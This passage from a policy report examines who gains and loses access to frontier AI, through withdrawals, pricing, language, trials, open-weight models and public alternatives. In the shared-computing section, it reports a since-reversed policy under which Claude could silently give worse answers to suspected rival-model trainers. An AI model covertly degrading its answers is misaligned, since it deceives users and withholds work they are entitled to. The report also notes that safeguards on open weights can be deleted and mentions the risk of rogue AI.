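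The National Security Agency's tests of AI models are classified, and Trump's order provides for sharing the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so the public may not learn how dangerous the government thinks a model is. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that in December Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the existence of unpublished discoveries, separate from Anthropic's, about cryptography now in use. These discoveries led US officials to urge a faster move to newer codes, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If AI helped to make the discoveries, they are an example of the second kind of exclusion, in which outsiders lack the knowledge itself, although officials did tell people how to respond.

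None of these secrets was commercial, but this is only weak evidence that commercial secrets are rare, because companies do not announce that they are hiding a drug target.

### How long the refusals lasted

| What people lost | Who decided | Who lost it | Main reason given | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, with the White House opposing one expansion | Everyone except chosen partners | Risk of cyberattacks | Never on general sale. Fable 5, of the same class but with safeguards, followed after nine weeks |
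| Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | Foreigners by order, and everyone in practice | Use by foreign military intelligence | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic's partners | Use by foreign military intelligence | 14 days for approved US institutions, at least 18 for foreign ones |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Everyone except about 20 companies | Time for security testing | 13 days |
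| Claude, for Chinese-owned companies abroad | Anthropic | Companies majority-owned from countries it does not serve | Links to foreign intelligence services, and competition | Since September 2025 |

A company or a government can cut off people's access to a frontier model within an evening. Security was the main reason in every row, and nobody in these cases set out to keep a population ignorant. Withdrawals for other reasons can also last. OpenEvidence blamed its withdrawal on regulation, and it had gone on for six months when iatroX checked in November.

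The restrictions that ended quickly arose because officials thought that the models themselves, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, might be unsafe. The developers could respond by adding a classifier or undergoing more tests, and they had strong commercial reasons to act quickly. Access to the strongest hacking abilities has also widened, though more slowly. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Mythos 5.1.

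Under Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies, a firm in Singapore can't pass a test to prove that its owner in Shanghai would resist the Chinese government, and it has no obvious way to get the ban lifted short of changing owners. A restriction based on who the customer is can continue for as long as two governments distrust each other, however safe the models become.

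## Surveys and field trials of who uses AI and what they gain

Most people who don't use AI live in countries where nobody has blocked their access to it. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI, which produces text or pictures on request, in the second quarter of 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives this estimate and the latest figures for the Global North and South. The earlier figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

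| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap between North and South, which Microsoft describes as widening, grew in percentage points but hardly changed in proportion. Use rose by about a quarter in both groups over the period, so people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South at both the beginning and the end.

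Microsoft bases these figures on anonymised data from its own products, which it adjusts for each country's population, internet use, and mix of devices and operating systems. The adjustment probably matters most in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone and few own a Windows computer. The measure counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

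### What the companies' own records add

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes the gap between countries in ChatGPT use per person as closing, because countries such as Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose in its ranking by messages per person. But a country can rise in the ranking while falling further behind the leader. A country that goes from 10 messages per person to 15 may overtake a neighbour at 14, but if the leading country goes from 100 to 150 over the same period, its lead over that country grows by half.

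Growth rates can also hide a widening gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the number of users has grown fastest, relative to July 2023, in countries low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, schooling and life expectancy. If use rises from 1% to 4% in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one, it has quadrupled in the poor country and only doubled in the rich one, but the gap has widened from 19 percentage points to 36.

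OpenAI's figures cover only individual plans. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that they exclude the company's enterprise and education products and its programming tool, Codex. Rich countries probably account for a large share of the excluded use, so the gap between rich and poor countries may be wider than the figures show. OpenAI also found that, among more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading ones used three times as much of the models' reasoning per person as the lagging ones.

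Use of Anthropic's Claude is more unequal across countries than use of AI in general. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore had 4.6 times its proportional share, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times, so use per working-age person was 23 times higher in Singapore than in Nigeria. The figures cover only Claude, so they leave out Nigerians who use ChatGPT instead.

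Income explains part of this pattern. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that income per person explained the differences between countries well, and that a country with 1% higher income per person typically had 0.7% more Claude use. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income would have about a fifth of its use. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the company's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the claim fails for middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

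In Microsoft's figures, richer countries do not always use AI more. In the first quarter of 2026, 23.1% of working-age South Africans used AI, according to IT-Online, compared with 12.4% of Thais, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), although Thailand is slightly richer. The United States ranked only 21st.

National averages don't show which groups within a country use AI less. People with typically female names now account for most ChatGPT use worldwide, but OpenAI found that men's share of use was highest in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. These findings are estimates because OpenAI infers gender from names, but they suggest that women in those countries are more likely to be left out.

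### Electricity, internet and skills

Microsoft also gives the shares of people who have electricity, internet access and basic digital skills. If each group is part of the one before, the shares show roughly where the South falls behind.

| | Global North | Global South | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Of those, use the internet | 91.8% | 73.9% | 1.24 |
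| Of those, have basic digital skills | 77.8% | 73.4% | 1.06 |
| Of those, use generative AI | 39.2% | 32.0% | 1.23 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives the overall ratio of 1.79 for the first quarter of 2026. Internet access accounts for slightly more of the gap than any other factor. The last row accounts for nearly as much, and covers all the reasons people who could already use a chatbot don't, including price, language and whether AI is useful for their work. The calculation is rough because the sources count different age groups and "basic skills" is a low standard.

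Internet access matters much more in the poorest countries than these averages suggest. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people were still offline, and that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet but only 23% in low-income ones. Making AI cheaper will not give the other 77% access to it until they have an internet connection. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also identifies weak management, institutions and data as obstacles. It recommends that developing countries adapt cheap "small AI" to local tasks and languages instead of building frontier models.

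Skills still matter after people start using AI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found people get better results from Claude the longer they have used it. Part of this may be selection, because people who get bad results tend to give up. But if experience does improve results, people who start late will be behind for a while, even with the same model at the same price.

### Prices and the token divide

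For about two years, companies offered their best models on free plans and charged $20 a month for premium features, according to Tulane University's *AI's Widening Digital Divide* (2026). The top subscriptions now cost around $200 a month. The table compares these prices with average national income per person, rounded from World Bank figures for 2024. It also includes OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States.

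| | Income per person per month | $8 plan | $20 plan | $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $7,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| India | $220 | 4% | 9% | 91% |
| Kenya | $180 | 4% | 11% | 111% |

Most people earn less than the average, so the real burden is usually heavier. The UN's Broadband Commission considers basic internet access affordable when it costs less than 2% of average monthly income. An ordinary Kenyan is therefore very unlikely to buy even the $20 plan. Free plans and lower local prices do widen access today. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India at 399 rupees, less than $5, and from November 2025 gave new subscribers there a free year. The blogger keroshan overlooks such offers when concluding, in *AI Is Not Egalitarian*, that people who missed the first wave already belong to an "excluded underclass". However, these offers are also how the hold-up problem begins.

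Tom Wheeler, the former US communications regulator, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close a divide "in access to intelligence itself". Falling prices did a great deal to spread mobile phones, but a phone is a single purchase, while AI use has no obvious upper limit.

A price cut that applies to everyone doesn't change the ratio between what a large AI budget and a small one can buy. Suppose tokens cost $10 per million. A person with $20 a month can buy 2 million. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Uber had spent its whole annual AI budget in four months and now caps spending at $1,500 per employee per month, which would buy 150 million. If the price falls by 90%, the individual can buy 20 million and the Uber employee 1.5 billion, which is still 75 times as many.

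The ratio may also grow, because companies find new uses for tokens as they get cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. A firm that once asked a model for a paragraph can now have AI agents work on a project overnight. If the price per token falls by 90% and the firm uses twenty times as many tokens, its bill doubles.

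How much harm this does depends on what people can do with the extra tokens. If a medical question takes 5,000 tokens, 2 million are enough for 400 questions a month, which is more than most people have. Someone with that allowance lacks little everyday knowledge, however much Uber spends. The divide is more serious for competitive or open-ended work, where the side that can afford more attempts wins. An August essay in Tech Policy Press describes a hypothetical restaurant owner in Texas, Maria, whose landlord, insurer and largest competitor all use AI against her, while she has only a free chatbot that times out. A few hundred good answers would help her a lot, but her opponents could still pay for more answers.

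### Language

An AI service that charges by the token can charge more for the same sentence in one language than in another. Tokens are the pieces, drawn from a fixed list, into which a program called a tokeniser splits text before a language model reads it. Developers usually build the list by starting with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joining the pairs that occur most often in a large sample. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while Tamil words stay in fragments. One Tamil character takes three bytes, so a token may hold only part of a character. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same text.

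When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it translated a short greeting into 20 languages and counted the tokens with its old and new tokenisers. The costs below assume a service that sends 100,000 such greetings at $10 per million tokens.

| | Tokens, old tokeniser | Cost | Tokens, new tokeniser | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | $27 | 24 | $24 |
| Tamil | 116 | $116 | 35 | $35 |

Tamil cost 4.3 times as much as English with the old tokeniser and about 1.5 times as much with the new one. The developer chose to make this change and needed no breakthrough to do it, so the extra cost is among the easier barriers to reduce. Similar reductions may take longer to reach languages with few speakers online. Using more tokens also slows replies and limits how much text fits in each conversation, even for someone on a free plan.

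The quality of AI answers has improved quickly in widely spoken languages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% in Japanese and 70% in English, according to results Microsoft collected. GPT-4o scored 80% in Japanese and 89% in English. By August 2025, on a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese (87%) than in English (85%). Microsoft attributes some of Japan's rapid growth in AI use to the models' better Japanese, though national policies also took effect in the same period and the models were improving in other ways too.

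Smaller languages have gained less. In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on professional translations of the same exam. The model scored around 90% in French and about 81% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in and around Nigeria, so it gave roughly twice as many wrong answers in Yoruba. Microsoft's 2026 comparison covers 14 languages besides English, out of about 7,000 in the world. The questions also come from an American exam, so a high score in Swahili does not show that a model can answer questions about Kenyan land law.

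More than half of ChatGPT's users now write mainly in a language other than English. Relative to starting share, use has grown fastest in Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese. Language therefore no longer prevents most speakers of large languages from using ChatGPT, but it may still limit what they find. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT often searches the web in English even when the question is in another language. Someone who asks in Arabic may therefore get a fluent Arabic answer drawn from English pages, which is little help if the knowledge they need is missing from the English web.

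### Trials in schools

Surveys can't show what people gain from AI, because those who choose to use it already differ from those who don't. Field trials avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen people access.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (Martín De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports a field trial run for the World Bank in Nigeria. For six weeks, first-year senior secondary pupils used Microsoft's Copilot in after-school English sessions guided by a teacher. The comparison group had no extra sessions. The programme raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about the 59th percentile. On a combined test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.

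De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is large partly because pupils there learn little in an ordinary year. Because the comparison group stayed at home, the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of extra lessons with a teacher. Pupils at every level benefited, but girls gained more than boys, and pupils who started with better marks gained more than those with worse ones.

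A trial in Ghana tested something closer to what a poor school could afford. Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) studied Rori, a mathematics tutor that works over WhatsApp on basic phones and slow connections, with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. Some schools added two half-hour Rori sessions a week for eight months, and the others kept their usual lessons. The pupils who used Rori improved by 0.37 standard deviations more. This is a large effect for such a cheap service, but with only 11 schools, one or two unusually good ones could have changed the result. The trial also shares the Nigerian trial's weakness, because the pupils with Rori got an extra hour of mathematics a week.

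### Trials at work

Clinicians in Nairobi made fewer mistakes with AI, but it is less clear that their patients' health improved. Penda Health, a chain of clinics, and OpenAI tested a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When staff later contacted patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so detecting a health benefit would require a much larger trial, preferably run by another group because OpenAI was involved in this one.

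Nicholas Otis and colleagues found that an AI adviser did not help small businesses on average. They gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide, then followed them for five months. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing well at the start improved their results by about 15% with the adviser, while those whose businesses were struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the weaker entrepreneurs tended to ask about harder problems. The owner of a failing shop may need capital or a better location, and plausible advice from a chatbot could lead them to spend money on the wrong remedy.

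Some evidence on farmers predates chatbots. Shawn Cole and Nilesh Fernando spent two years studying a telephone service in Gujarat, India, where cotton farmers could record questions for human agricultural experts. Farmers given access trusted the service and adopted many of the inputs it recommended, but on average they would not have paid what it cost to run during the study. AI could remove this main obstacle by making such a service far cheaper. However, the trial didn't test whether farmers would trust a chatbot's advice or whether that advice would be as good.

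In *Generative AI at Work*, a non-randomised study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents, mostly in the Philippines, as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and weaker performers improved most, while the best agents gained little speed and lost a little quality.

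The results probably differ from Kenya's because the work was different. The support assistant learned from thousands of conversations about the same product, so it could suggest the best agents' methods to the newest ones. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. AI seems to help weaker workers most when somebody has already chosen the task, and stronger workers most when judging the advice is part of the job. This is a guess from a handful of studies, but it also fits the Nigerian result, since pupils with better English could get more out of an English-language tutor.

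This evidence does not show that AI helps the poorest people most. The Nigerian pupils had computers, a connection and a teacher, and the Kenyan entrepreneurs had phones with WhatsApp. A trial can't begin until its participants have a device and a connection, so its results apply to people who already have both.

### What happens when the help stops

Two studies also observed people after they lost access to AI. In the first, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) followed nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey as they practised mathematics. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers, and a third had only notes and a textbook. During practice, the pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the third group, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127%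 higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the third group, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the third group.

The customer-support agents fared better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during outages of the AI assistant, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Losing access therefore does more harm to people who used AI instead of learning than to people who learned from it, and the Turkish results suggest that the product's design can affect which of these happens.

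Both losses were brief, and the people affected could still turn to textbooks, teachers or colleagues. Neither study can show what would happen after twenty years of reliance on AI, if the textbooks had gone out of print. Adoption figures don't measure how secure anyone's access is. Microsoft's 16.2% for the Global South includes both people with a model on their own computer and people whose free plan could end next month. The figures and trials show that access is unequal and often valuable, but not whether a company or government will later deny it.

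## Tests of open and public alternatives

If a company or government cut people off from AI, the harm would depend on how soon they could get similar help elsewhere. China recovered by building its own models, which few other countries could afford to do. The rest would need a model that somebody else has published, one trained by a public institution, shared computers for researchers, or a rival supplier that is easy to switch to.

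### What open weights leave out

Publishing a model's weights weakens the denial step, because the developer can't take the copies back. It also makes exclusion less durable, as long as open models stay only months behind closed ones. Developers outside the richest countries already build on open tools. Digital Watch's *WS #208 Democratising Access to AI with Open Source LLMs* describes Taina, an assistant built in the Dominican Republic from open-source tools and local data to reflect the country's language and culture. It also describes two Brazilian projects in Portuguese, Tucano and Maritaca. In *Openness in AI development*, a post for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) draws on existing initiatives to argue that openness can give people more agency over AI.

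In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) credit open-weight models with broadening access to powerful tools. But the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels institute that published their study, acknowledges that there is still little comprehensive evidence of how advanced open-weight models have affected economies and societies.

Elizabeth Seger, who directs digital policy research at the British think tank Demos, said in a Carnegie Council podcast that a user with a model's weights and the right software can retrain it for a new purpose, good or bad, at relatively little cost. But to learn how the developer made the model, she explained, the user also needs the training code, the data and a record of the decisions along the way.

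Seger concludes that most of the harm from open release requires only the weights, while many of the benefits require much more. A university that has only the weights can adapt the model but can't rebuild it with newer data, so it has to wait for the developer's next release.

Running the model is another obstacle, though a shrinking one. In May 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft announced a laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion parameters, according to the political scientist Allison Stanger. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 25 times that size. Stanger adds that an AI agent on someone's own laptop may still work under permissions that its vendor wrote and can change.

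### A public model from Switzerland

The Swiss public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL published a language model called Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They released the data, code and methods along with the weights, so others can rebuild it. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* lists versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model*, the larger one took three months to train on more than 4,000 chips, and its 15 trillion tokens of training text cover over 1,000 languages.

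EPFL's *Apertus* puts the public investment, which also covered some related models, at over 10 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) plus funding from the universities' governing board. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, the computing would have cost about $20 million, a fifth of the cost of training a model like GPT-4. The project also trains specialists, and SATW's *Compliant by design* notes that few students elsewhere get to work on a modern AI model. The centre's supercomputer uses Nvidia chips, so this public alternative still relies on American hardware.

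The first version of the Swiss AI model Apertus disappointed many people, partly because they expected a Swiss ChatGPT. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that some users were calling it "unusable" within weeks. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* explains that the developers meant it as a base for other organisations to adapt. Version 1.5, from July 2026, can interpret images and handle texts four times as long. Ibrahim finds that it is closing the gap with its rivals but is still weak on key tasks. The project claims that it competes with the top open models of the same size, which is a modest claim because Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 40 times bigger.

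Apertus does have practical uses. The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino is introducing it to translate sensitive documents on the canton's own systems, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The model has also become much better at Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), a Swiss trade-press report, attributes part of the improvement to the Romansh language association's translation system. A commercial developer would have little reason to work on such a small language.

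The Romansh association chose to help, but other communities may have no say in how developers use their language. The Carnegie Endowment warns that openness can threaten African communities' ownership of their data, even when it is meant to include them.

Apertus had four million downloads after a year, but downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times and someone who uses it through a website doesn't download it. Public AI, a nonprofit, runs such a website for Apertus and other public models, including EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA. In September 2026, the Apertus team arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)). This gives the team a small amount of the kind of user data that closed laboratories collect in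 huge quantities.

Apertus reduces concentration among model developers, but much less among the companies that supply their hardware. Amazon and Intel both help to run Public AI's service, for example. Kaltheuner and Saari argue in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (2026) that even when European AI companies succeed, much of the value goes to American AI laboratories and cloud companies. They doubt that public money for data centres and model-building will change this, and cite Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a site where people share open models.

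Countries poorer than Switzerland have even fewer options. Sadki (2026) writes in *You cannot download a data centre* that most developing countries cannot hope to control their own hardware but may be able to control their own models. A health ministry that lost every commercial service could keep translating and summarising documents with a public model such as Apertus, but it would lose the more advanced help those services gave.

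### Shared computing for researchers

Academic researchers can build new models only if they have enough chips. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues that AI is moving towards a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only if a few private companies let them. Writing in July 2026, he cites an Anthropic policy under which users who seemed to be training rival AI systems could get worse answers without being told. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

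The policy would have denied access in a way that was especially hard to notice. A researcher whom Anthropic refused outright could go elsewhere, but one who got worse answers might think the experiment was at fault.

Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share computing on the scale of a leading laboratory, access to the best models, and engineers to keep everything running. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Researchers at the Open Frontier meeting resolved to build it, but his essay doesn't give a size or budget. If it worked, it would reduce concentration by adding another organisation able to train strong models, and give outsiders a way to catch up.

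Switzerland already has a smaller version. More than 800 researchers share over 20 million GPU hours a year on the supercomputer that trained Apertus, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*, which calls this the world's largest open effort of its kind. Twenty million hours a year equals about 2,300 chips running day and night. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought the equivalent of nearly 300 times as many AI chips into China.

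Konwinski concedes that a commons could never match the largest laboratories' budgets, but he hopes scarcity would push researchers towards methods those laboratories overlook. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model lends this some support. His other argument, that the internet stayed open because particular people chose to keep it open, is weaker, because anyone can copy an internet protocol for free, whereas a frontier model costs billions and somebody would have to pay for each new generation.

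### Moving to another assistant

Portability, the right to move one's data between assistants, would make people less dependent on any one assistant. An assistant becomes more useful as it accumulates a person's history, corrections and preferences, and without portability the person loses them by switching. Stanger writes that a person who can't leave is "a subject" rather than a citizen, and compares portability to keeping a phone number when changing networks.

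In the hospital example from the hold-up problem, moving to a rival AI company cost a one-time $50,000, or $10,000 a year over five years, so the existing supplier could charge $10,000 a year more than its rival. If portability cut the cost of moving to $10,000, the supplier could charge only $2,000 a year more.

An assistant's data is harder to move than a phone number, which works the same way on every network. Since 2018, EU law has entitled people to a machine-readable copy of personal data they gave a company, but a rival's assistant still has to be able to interpret it. A business that has paid to retrain a closed model can take its training examples elsewhere but not the retrained weights. Portability also requires another provider to switch to, so it would have helped foreign customers very little in late June 2026, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding their newest models.

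### Stanger's library proposal

In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution* (September 2026), Stanger lists portability as one of four promises that she thinks should come with any acceptable AI system.

| Promise | What it requires | Step it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Tiering | Users prove who and where they are, but only for the most dangerous capabilities. Everything else stays open to everyone | Denial, by limiting it to a few subjects |
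| Privacy | Operators can prove what their machines are running but can't read what users do | Denial aimed at particular people because of what they ask |
| Federation | Local institutions run their own systems, which connect through open protocols | Concentration |
| Portability | Users can take their accumulated data to another provider | Dependence |

Apple already offers a version of the privacy promise in its Private Cloud Compute service. Stanger compares tiering to a driving licence, because it establishes identity without requiring anyone to "swear allegiance". But if a system checks where users are, a government can more easily order its operator to exclude foreigners. Anthropic could not do this in June because it didn't know which users were foreign. A credential that proved only that someone was a qualified security researcher, without revealing nationality, would reduce this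 risk.

The federation would be made up of small AI systems called Kami, an idea of Audrey Tang and the Oxford researcher Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green. The name stands for Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence and also refers to Japanese folk spirits that belong to a single place. Each Kami serves one community, has a fixed limit on its computing power, and shuts down on a set date unless the community votes to keep it. In Stanger's example of a county historical society, the Kami's charter lasts three years. When a resident notices a misdated photograph, the correction goes into the society's archive, which remains even if the Kami is shut down.

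Stanger wants public libraries to run many of these systems. The United States has about 9,000 libraries with 17,000 branches. They are locally governed and used to sharing catalogues and books without a company in charge. She once favoured universities, but now thinks they depend too heavily on AI companies for computing and research credits to write rules for those companies.

Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million per institution. She estimates that the full national system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. The upper figure works out to $15 billion a year, about 2% of the $700 billion that she expects the large cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2026. She provides the full derivation of her estimates only on request.

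Even at these prices, the proposal would do more to preserve local knowledge than to replace a frontier model. A Kami with a century of county records can't design a drug, and the limit on its computing power would rule out such work. Each library would also have to obtain a base model, probably an open-weight one such as Apertus. The proposal would help most against dependence, because people would still have a local source that they knew how to use and correct.

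### What Taiwan has tested

Stanger writes that practices like these already run "at state scale" in Taiwan, though her evidence mostly concerns public deliberation. In 2024, the government used a text-message lottery to recruit 447 representative citizens for an online discussion of how platforms should deal with deepfake investment scams. Many initially supported making platforms disclose how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points once they had weighed the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the participants' concerns had influenced a new anti-fraud law.

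Bowling Green, Kentucky, used the same open-source platform to ask residents what the area should become over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part and proposed 4,000 ideas. Both exercises suggest that ordinary people can give useful answers to policy questions, but neither tested tiered access, portability or a library's AI.

In the part of the Taiwanese approach closest to access to knowledge, the government publishes information openly, lets people check it together and records each change, a practice Tang borrowed from Wikipedia. Tang credits this approach with raising trust in government from about 9% in 2014 to more than 70% in 2020. Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid unusually well, so the rise probably had several causes.

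### The case for restriction

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, thinks wider access to some AI capabilities could be disastrous, whereas every route described so far assumes that wider access is good. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he accepts that open-weight models help safety research, including his own group's, and help to share power. But he says nobody can stop bad actors from using them. Anyone who downloads a model can delete its filters, which isn't possible with a closed model because the filters run on its owner's computers. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reports his warning that open models could ultimately be more dangerous than powerful closed ones like Mythos.

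Seger adds that openness may work less well for AI than it did for ordinary software. Programmers can usually repair a flaw in an open-source program quickly, but if users find a way to make an AI model dangerous, the repair may require progress on getting models to behave as intended, a problem researchers have only partly solved after years of work.

Restricting access to an AI model can also protect people who are denied it, such as a bank in Lagos that installs the software repaired with the model's help. Suppose the model finds 10,000 serious software flaws and programmers can repair 500 a month. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers can start with all 10,000 flaws. If only defenders have it for the first year, 4,000 flaws are left when attackers get it, and those are repaired over the next eight months.

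This argument justifies a delay, which may be short for Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that open Chinese models would have the same capabilities within a year and a half (Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026)). Biological weapons are a harder case because defences against a new pathogen spread far more slowly than a software update, so the same reasoning could justify withholding knowledge about such weapons indefinitely.

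### The case for openness

A series of short restrictions can still produce lasting exclusion. If each new model stays restricted for 18 months, a newer one will have replaced it at the frontier by the time the public gets it, so the public will always be 18 months behind. Meanwhile, the people with access can use the restricted model to build its successor, which is how Howard's "haves" would increase their lead.

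Konwinski thinks many leaders of the AI companies are thoughtful, but that good intentions "are not a governance system". He also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, because medicine, aviation and engineering improved when people could challenge assumptions openly and find mistakes. This argument is persuasive for faults in the models themselves, but less so for a working recipe for a pathogen, which is dangerous because it is correct.

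Political freedom is another reason to want open models. A dissident has good reason to want a model that no company can switch off and no government can monitor through the company's records. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) goes further and calls open models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That is an exaggeration, since activists fought it for centuries without them.

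*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) argues that both camps in the industry are leading to the same future. Seger's distinctions help explain how that could be true. She separates four things people mean by democratising AI: letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and giving the public a say in governing it. Open release mainly helps with development. A company could publish a model's weights and still keep the profits and make all the important decisions.

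### Bengio's public good

Bengio doesn't fully side with either camp. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) describes three kinds of catastrophe: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Publishing everything makes chaos more likely, while leaving everything to a few companies makes concentration of power more likely. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Bengio objected to private individuals deciding the fate of everyone's infrastructure and asked, "What about all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access?"

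He wants the world to manage advanced AI as a global public good. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises this as not leaving the technology solely to markets or rivalry between states. To an economist, a public good is open to everyone, like street lighting. A dangerous model under strict control isn't one, but the protection it provides could be. Only two laboratories officially hold live smallpox virus, for instance, yet everyone benefits from the disease's eradication.

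The comparison works for dangers but much less well for knowledge. Few people need smallpox virus, but a model that can help design a pathogen may also be the best one for designing a vaccine. Bengio's approach would therefore need a way to separate the two uses, or at least to ensure that the vaccine reaches countries that don't have the model.

### Could graded access satisfy both sides?

Seger thinks the debate over open AI models involves false choices. A model can be partly open, different rules can apply to different models, and a developer can keep a model closed while people study its effects, then open it later. The levels between open and closed differ mainly in what users can change and whether the owner can withdraw access.

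| What the owner provides | What outsiders can do | Can they remove the safeguards? | Can the owner end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat service or programming interface | Ask questions and build apps | No, though some people find ways round them | Yes |
| A research or fine-tuning interface | Also study the model or retrain it for a purpose | Only as far as the interface allows | Yes |
| The weights | Also run, change and copy the model | Yes | No |
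| The weights, training code and data | Also rebuild the model | Yes | No |

No single level of openness satisfies both sides, because supporters of restriction want somebody to be able to withdraw access and supporters of openness want to prevent that. A compromise would have to vary the rules by capability or over time.

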